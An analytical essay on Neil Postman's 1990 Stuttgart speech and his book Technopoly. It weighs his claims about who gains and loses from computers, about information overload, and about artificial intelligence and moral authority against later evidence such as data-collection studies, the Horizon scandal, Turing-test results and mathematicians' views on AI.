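Postman said nobody could dispute that computers had made large organizations such as armies, airlines, banks and tax agencies more powerful, and that researchers in physics and other sciences could no longer do without computers. He then asked what computers had done for steelworkers, greengrocers, teachers, mechanics, musicians, bakers, bricklayers and dentists. He answered that powerful institutions could now see more of these people's private affairs, track them more easily and make decisions about them that they couldn't understand. Advertisers and political organizations found them easy targets, he said, and schools taught their children to operate computers instead of teaching them more valuable things.

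Postman said the winners, including most of the speakers at the conference, encouraged the losers to be enthusiastic about computers. They promised neater chequebooks, better-kept recipes and more logical shopping lists. He did not think this was a conspiracy, because the winners often don't know where a technology will lead either. He repeated the passage in *Technopoly* with small changes.

Postman divides winners from losers too neatly. Dentists, whom he counts among the losers, have bank accounts and take flights, so some of what banks and airlines gained reached them too. Honest taxpayers benefit when a tax agency catches more cheats. Postman (1998) loosened the division slightly in *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, adding that a technology may not affect some people at all. But he still sorted people into groups, when the same person can gain in one way and lose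 in another. He also wasn't a reliable judge of who would lose. He told his Stuttgart audience that television would probably make schoolteachers obsolete in the long run, but they are still teaching more than 35 years later.

The blogger at Quiet Babylon thought Postman had missed the benefits for ordinary people because he overlooked how cheap computing power would become. The blogger could do accounts at home and use tools such as Google and Wikipedia to find a way through the flood of information. The blogger wrote that Postman would call miners replaced by an automatic drilling machine losers because they had lost their jobs, when they were winners because they no longer had to go down a mine. A miner with a family to feed might side with Postman, but the blogger was largely right about computers. The baker of 1990 had little use for one, while a baker today can take orders, advertise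 and keep accounts with a phone.

Some of these benefits arrived while Postman still doubted them. In *Virtual Students, Digital Classrooms*, an essay for The Nation in October 1995, he found it hard to imagine research scientists around the world helping thousands of pupils with their science projects by video link. A computer scientist replied, in a letter the magazine did not print, that researchers were already advising pupils every day in an online discussion group called k12.ed.science. Postman had doubted that scientists would want to help, but some were already doing so without pay, though not through thousands of video calls, and few schools were online in 1995.

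His warnings about tracking and advertising have held up much better. At the 1995 journalism conference, the newspaper executive Nancy Hicks Maynard described a Nebraska paper with a circulation of 15,000 that had its entire town in a database. Reporters used it to find stories, and the advertising side used it to plan direct marketing, according to Nieman Reports. That October, Frontline's American television documentary *High Stakes in Cyberspace* opened with the claim that companies were spending billions online to find out everything they could about its viewers.

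Postman had said much the same five years earlier, when hardly anyone was online, and data collection has since grown enormously. For *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), US Federal Trade Commission staff studied nine large social media and video companies, including Facebook and YouTube, and found that they collected vast amounts of data about both users and non-users and could keep some of it indefinitely. Most of the companies' revenue came from targeted advertising.

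Postman and the blogger were both right, often about the same product. A free search engine solves a real problem for someone looking up a recipe, and does it in a second. It also solves a problem for advertisers, who want to find people who cook. Advertisers pay the company that runs the search engine, which gives the company a reason to put their problem first when the two conflict.

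## From the speech to Technopoly and to artificial intelligence

Postman reused most of the speech in his 1992 book *Technopoly*, some of it word for word. In Stuttgart he had blamed people's confusion on the loss of a shared world-view. The book adds a long history of that loss and uses the term "technopoly" for the kind of society he thought resulted.

### Three kinds of culture

Postman sorted cultures by the relation between their tools and their beliefs. In a tool-using culture, people invent tools to solve urgent physical problems or to serve religion, art and politics, and their beliefs limit how they may use the tools. His examples include the samurai's code for when to draw his sword, and Pope Innocent II's ban on using the crossbow against Christians. He thought all cultures were tool-using until the 17th century.

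In a technocracy, people are driven to invent, and their inventions threaten to displace tradition. Postman dated the first technocracy to England in the later 18th century, around the time of James Watt's steam engine. Older beliefs survived in tension with the new ones. Mark Twain lost a lot of money on inventions and wrote lovingly about cotton mills, but he also wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, which Postman read as a celebration of life before machines.

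A technopoly is a culture that takes its authority, satisfactions and orders from technology. Postman also called it "totalitarian technocracy", although nobody in it bans older beliefs. Those beliefs become irrelevant because words such as "truth", "privacy" and "intelligence" take on new meanings that suit the technology. In 1992 he thought the United States was the only technopoly. He admitted that any starting date was arbitrary but chose the autumn of 1910, when witnesses at a federal hearing argued that railways could raise wages and still cut costs by using the methods of the engineer Frederick Taylor. In Taylor's book on scientific management, published the next year, Postman found the beliefs that efficiency is the main goal of work and thought, and that calculation is better than human judgement.

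The boundaries are blurry, as Postman partly admitted. In the 12th century, Saint Bernard tried to close the mills because prostitutes looked for customers there, but he failed because the economy needed the mills. So the need for a tool could already override people's beliefs in a culture where those beliefs were supposed to determine how tools were used.

Postman's choice of the United States as the only technopoly is also odd. More than nine in ten Americans at the time told pollsters that they believed in God, while religion had much less influence in Japan and several European countries, which Postman thought were still trying to become technopolies. He could answer that belief in God no longer guided how Americans acted, and he did write that religious tradition seriously bound fewer and fewer people, but he gave no figures. Without a test of how much a belief must guide people to count,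 it is hard to tell whether he called a country a technopoly because it differed from a technocracy or because he particularly disliked it.

### What he kept and what he changed

Chapter 4, *The Improbable World*, contains the prank about the éclairs, the deck of cards, the printing figures and the questions about a lack of information. Chapter 1 contains the passages on winners and losers, the clock and Gutenberg. Most of the changes from the speech are small.

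| Passage | Speech, 1990 | Book, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Éclair study | Harvard, six times a day | University of Minnesota, three times a day |
| Jogging study | University of Stuttgart | Johns Hopkins |
| Who believed or half-believed it | "most people" | "about two-thirds" |
| Source of the remark on medieval credulity | George Orwell | George Bernard Shaw |
| Who had an ordered world-view | Medieval Europeans | All tool-using cultures |
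| Creation at 9 a.m. in 4004 BC | A medieval belief | A product of the late 16th century's "passion for exactitude" |
| Conflicts not due to a lack of information | Kuwait, a possible war between Iraq and the US | The Middle East, South Africa, Northern Ireland |
| "Cultural AIDS" | A metaphor | An acronym for "Anti-Information Deficiency Syndrome" |

"About two-thirds" makes the prank sound more like an experiment, but Postman still didn't say how many people he had tried it on. He added that his colleagues were most credulous when he credited the studies to Minnesota or Johns Hopkins, while Stanford and MIT gave "only fair results". If that is true, they were reacting to the source of the claim, which doesn't fit the idea that they had no reason to disbelieve anything.

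The chapter's new treatment of the Creation date is an improvement, since the date isn't medieval. Postman also cut the 10,000 angels on the head of a pin. These were the speech's two examples of medieval beliefs. In the chapter he uses neither as an example, yet he extends his claim about an ordered world-view from medieval Europe to every tool-using culture, without evidence that would cover so many.

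Either writer could have been the source of the remark on credulity. In his *Preface to Saint Joan* (1924), Shaw wrote, "Our credulity is grosser than that of the Middle Ages." Postman made the weaker claim that the two ages are about equally credulous. Shaw's best example was that people believe the earth is round, though not one in a hundred could give the physical reasons. He was partly teasing, and added that he didn't mean the earth was flat.

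Orwell (1946) thought Shaw was exaggerating but took up the challenge in *The Flat Earth theory*, a column for the magazine Tribune. He tried to prove to himself that the earth is round and found that he relied mostly on experts. He concluded that people were credulous partly because they now had to carry so much knowledge. In Stuttgart, Postman described his own explanation as "off at a right angle" to Orwell's, but Orwell had already come quite close to it. Shaw, whom Postman credited in 1992, also remarked that medieval theologians never claimed to know the number of dancing angels, which contradicts one of Postman's examples from 1990.

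When Postman reused the speech's passage on winners and losers in *Technopoly*, he cut his jab at the conference speakers and softened his forecast about schoolteachers, saying only that television "may" gradually end their careers. He also cut a sentence in which the winners promise people that they will be able to vote, shop and get all the information they want at home. That was a pity, because shopping and looking things up at home have turned out to matter much more than the neater chequebooks the winners also promise.

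He added a story from Plato's *Phaedrus* about Thamus, an Egyptian king who warned the inventor of writing that it would give people a reputation for wisdom without the reality. Postman thought Thamus was right about this but wrong to see nothing good in writing, and he admitted that people accused him of the same one-sidedness. The chapter also introduces his idea that technological change is "ecological", in the way that removing caterpillars from a habitat changes everything that depended on them. This makes it much harder to draw up the list of gains and losses he had wanted from the computer scientists, since the largest effects may be far from the machine.

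### How the defences failed

The speech has only a few sentences on the "information immune system". In chapter 5 of *Technopoly*, Postman described it as a set of institutions that keep some information out. Judges keep hearsay from juries, universities leave astrology out of their courses, and parents keep some subjects from their children. Each institution decides what to leave out using a theory of what matters. Postman readily accepted that these theories oversimplify, because that makes them useful. It also makes them vulnerable, since new information keeps turning up that doesn't fit.

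In Technopoly, Postman argued that after printing, the West had more than two hundred years in which no important invention changed the form, volume or speed of information, so schools, newspapers and governments had time to adapt. Then the telegraph, photography, broadcasting and computers arrived within about a century. This claim is more interesting than the one in the speech because it makes the pace of change matter as well as the amount of information. But he understated how much changed during those two hundred years. The French government was sending messages between hilltop towers by 1794, and The Times of London was printing by steam in 1814.

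In Postman's account, as the old defences weakened, Americans came to rely on bureaucracy, experts and techniques such as intelligence tests and opinion polls. These also reduce information. A standard form, for example, leaves out anything that has no box. Postman thought this worked well enough for sewers and space rockets but was disastrous for education, law and family life, because bureaucracy provides no theory of what matters except efficiency. He also mocked the idea that anyone could be an expert in making friends.

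One of Postman's examples weakens his argument. He counted political parties as part of the immune system too, and recalled growing up in a Democratic household where anything Republicans said was "rubbish". The rule saved time, but it sorted information by who supplied it rather than by whether it was true. This defence has not failed, and it seems that at least this kind of filter does very well when information is abundant. Americans' party loyalties have become more hostile since 1992, while the supply of information has grown enormously.

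### Machines that seem to think

Postman mentioned artificial intelligence in only one sentence of the speech, where he predicted that the geniuses of computing would build it and call it "the way to self-knowledge". He obviously thought they would be wrong. In chapter 7 of *Technopoly*, he also said that machines could never think, a claim he didn't make in the speech.

The chapter's discussion of AI starts with the English mathematician Alan Turing. In Postman's account, Turing showed in 1936 that a machine could, for many practical purposes, behave like a human solving problems, and said he would call a machine intelligent if it could hold up its end of a typed conversation. This account combines two papers, since Turing didn't propose the conversation test until 1950. Postman then said Weizenbaum's program ELIZA showed "how easy it was to meet Turing's test". ELIZA mostly turned people's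 statements into questions. If you mentioned your mother, it might ask why you were interested in your mother. Some users refused to believe they were talking to a machine.

But fooling someone who isn't looking for a machine is much easier than passing Turing's test, in which a judge knows that one of the two parties is a machine and tries to work out which. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test in 2025 with five-minute conversations. Judges picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular kind of person, 73% of the time. Newer programs therefore pass the test, but ELIZA, which Postman said met it, does not.

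Postman mainly objected to treating people as "information processors". He thought that computing had encouraged people to go from saying that humans are like machines in some ways to saying that humans are machines, and then that machines are human. His best example was John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy said that his thermostat had three beliefs: that it was too hot, too cold or just right. Postman objected that this defines a belief as something a device does and leaves out the state of mind behind it.

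This is a reasonable complaint about the word "belief", but McCarthy could say a thermostat has beliefs without thinking it was human. Postman gave little argument for his own view that machines cannot feel or understand. He called the uniqueness of the human mind a "plain fact" and defined meaning to include feelings and sensations that people sometimes cannot put into symbols. By that definition, clever behaviour could never show that a machine understands anything. The theorems that AI systems now prove don't refute him, but his view doesn't help predict what such systems will be able to do.

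It also doesn't support what he said in Stuttgart. People learn about themselves by keeping a diary, even though a diary understands nothing. If AI is a bad way to learn about oneself, there must be some other reason, such as that it flatters its users or saves them the trouble of thinking.

The strongest part of the chapter is its discussion of "agentic shift," a term Postman borrowed from the psychologist Stanley Milgram for the way people pass responsibility for a decision to something more abstract than themselves. This argument doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. A bank clerk says that the computers are down, so nobody at the bank is at fault. An official says that the computer has determined something, and people accept it. Postman, who ran a university department, admitted that he had occasionally used this excuse himself and that nobody had yet replied, "Garbage in, garbage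 out."

A terrible example came between 1999 and 2015, when British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Managers and prosecutors decided to pursue these cases, but they treated the software's figures as conclusive.

Postman didn't always follow his own advice. He complained that people say "The computer calculates" when they mean that they use it to calculate. But in the same chapter, he wrote that the computer "claims sovereignty" over human experience and "argues" that our worst problems need technical solutions. Those sentences also leave out the people who build, sell and use computers.

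### Pencils and computers

Nancy Kaplan, a critic of *Technopoly* who wrote about electronic literacy, pointed out a similar muddle in the book. Kaplan (1995), in *What Neil Postman has to say*, put long extracts from it online to accompany her essay on hypertext, so that Postman could represent his own views. She interrupted the extracts once, where Postman had written that there are no "great computerers" as there are great writers, painters or musicians. Kaplan replied that there are no great "pencilers" or "brushers" either, and asked, "What is this guy thinking?"

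She was right about the comparison. A computer corresponds to a pencil, and programmers, or anyone who makes something good with a computer, correspond to writers. Postman conceded that there were great programmers but thought their greatness was only a kind of ingenuity. The objection can go further than Kaplan's joke. If a pencil has no message of its own, perhaps a computer doesn't either, and its effects on a culture depend on what people do with it and who decides.

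The best answer is in Postman's chapter on Thamus. The king worried about writing itself, whatever people wrote, because anyone who can write things down has less need to remember them. In the same way, computers make it very easy to count and store things, so people with different purposes will all count and store more. This is a good reply, but it establishes only a tendency, which people can resist. Postman also hedged, saying that computers were "for the moment" more like a means of transport than a means of expression, and might yet become a new kind of book. Three years later, Kaplan was publishing her extracts and her essay on the web.

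Cal Newport, an American computer scientist, later credited people with more choice over technology than Postman had. In *It's Time to Dismantle the Technopoly*, published in The New Yorker in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, he argued for "techno-selectionism", the view that a society can accept some inventions and reject others. Postman thought a culture could refuse a technology, but that "it plays out its hand" once people let it in.

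### Moral advice from a computer

In Stuttgart, Postman said that the computer "cannot provide an organizing moral framework" and "cannot tell us what questions are worth asking". Few people in 1990 would have disagreed. People now often discuss both with AI systems. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so this share comes to roughly 340 million a week.

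The case against Postman is that AI can help people with moral questions. A current model can give a decent list of things to think about before ending a marriage. It can also explain a moral framework, such as Kant's, Aristotle's or the prophet Micah's, and apply it to the user's situation. Postman wrote that the Bible gives people a theory of the meaning of life and rules for how to behave. If a printed book can do that, it is hard to see why a machine that can quote, explain and answer questions about the book cannot.

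His defenders could reply that the Bible guided people because whole communities accepted it, taught it to their children and ignored what conflicted with it. An AI system will give you one framework, then another if you don't like the first, much like Postman's shuffled deck. It can answer a question but has no authority to settle it, and it may have no purpose of its own that would make it care how the question is settled.

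This is true, but a book also has no such authority until people grant it. Postman's claim is now false if "provide" means giving people a framework they can use. If it means making the framework binding on them, the claim is true, but it applies to books as well as computers.

The speech and the book's chapter on blame together raise a better worry, which is that people will mistake an AI system for a neutral machine. The companies that make these systems write down the values they want them to show, and train them accordingly. So the computer does come with something like a moral framework, and people at a company chose much of it. Someone who takes its advice about a divorce as a neutral verdict is making the mistake that Postman noticed at the bank. Training can also produce behaviour that nobody intended, which makes it harder to say who is responsible, though the company still decided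 to release the system.

Mathematicians have recently made a complaint much like Postman's about which questions are worth asking, whether or not they had him in mind. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the goal of understanding. For most of history the proxy worked well, since somebody usually had to understand a hard problem to solve it, but a machine can now produce a proof before any person understands why the result is true.

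Postman thought something similar had happened to information, which once helped people solve their problems but came to be produced for its own sake. The mathematicians have the stronger case, because it is fairly easy to tell whether they have the understanding they want. Someone who understands a proof can explain it and use its ideas elsewhere, whereas Postman never said how anyone would measure a recovery from "spiritual emptiness". But a correct proof is also a better starting point than junk mail, because people can study it and may come to understand it later.

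The famous problems are also ones mathematicians had already judged worth solving, so solving them is weak evidence that AI can choose good problems. Models readily generate new problems, but nobody has a way to check whether a problem is worth solving that is similar to the way a computer checks whether a proof is correct.
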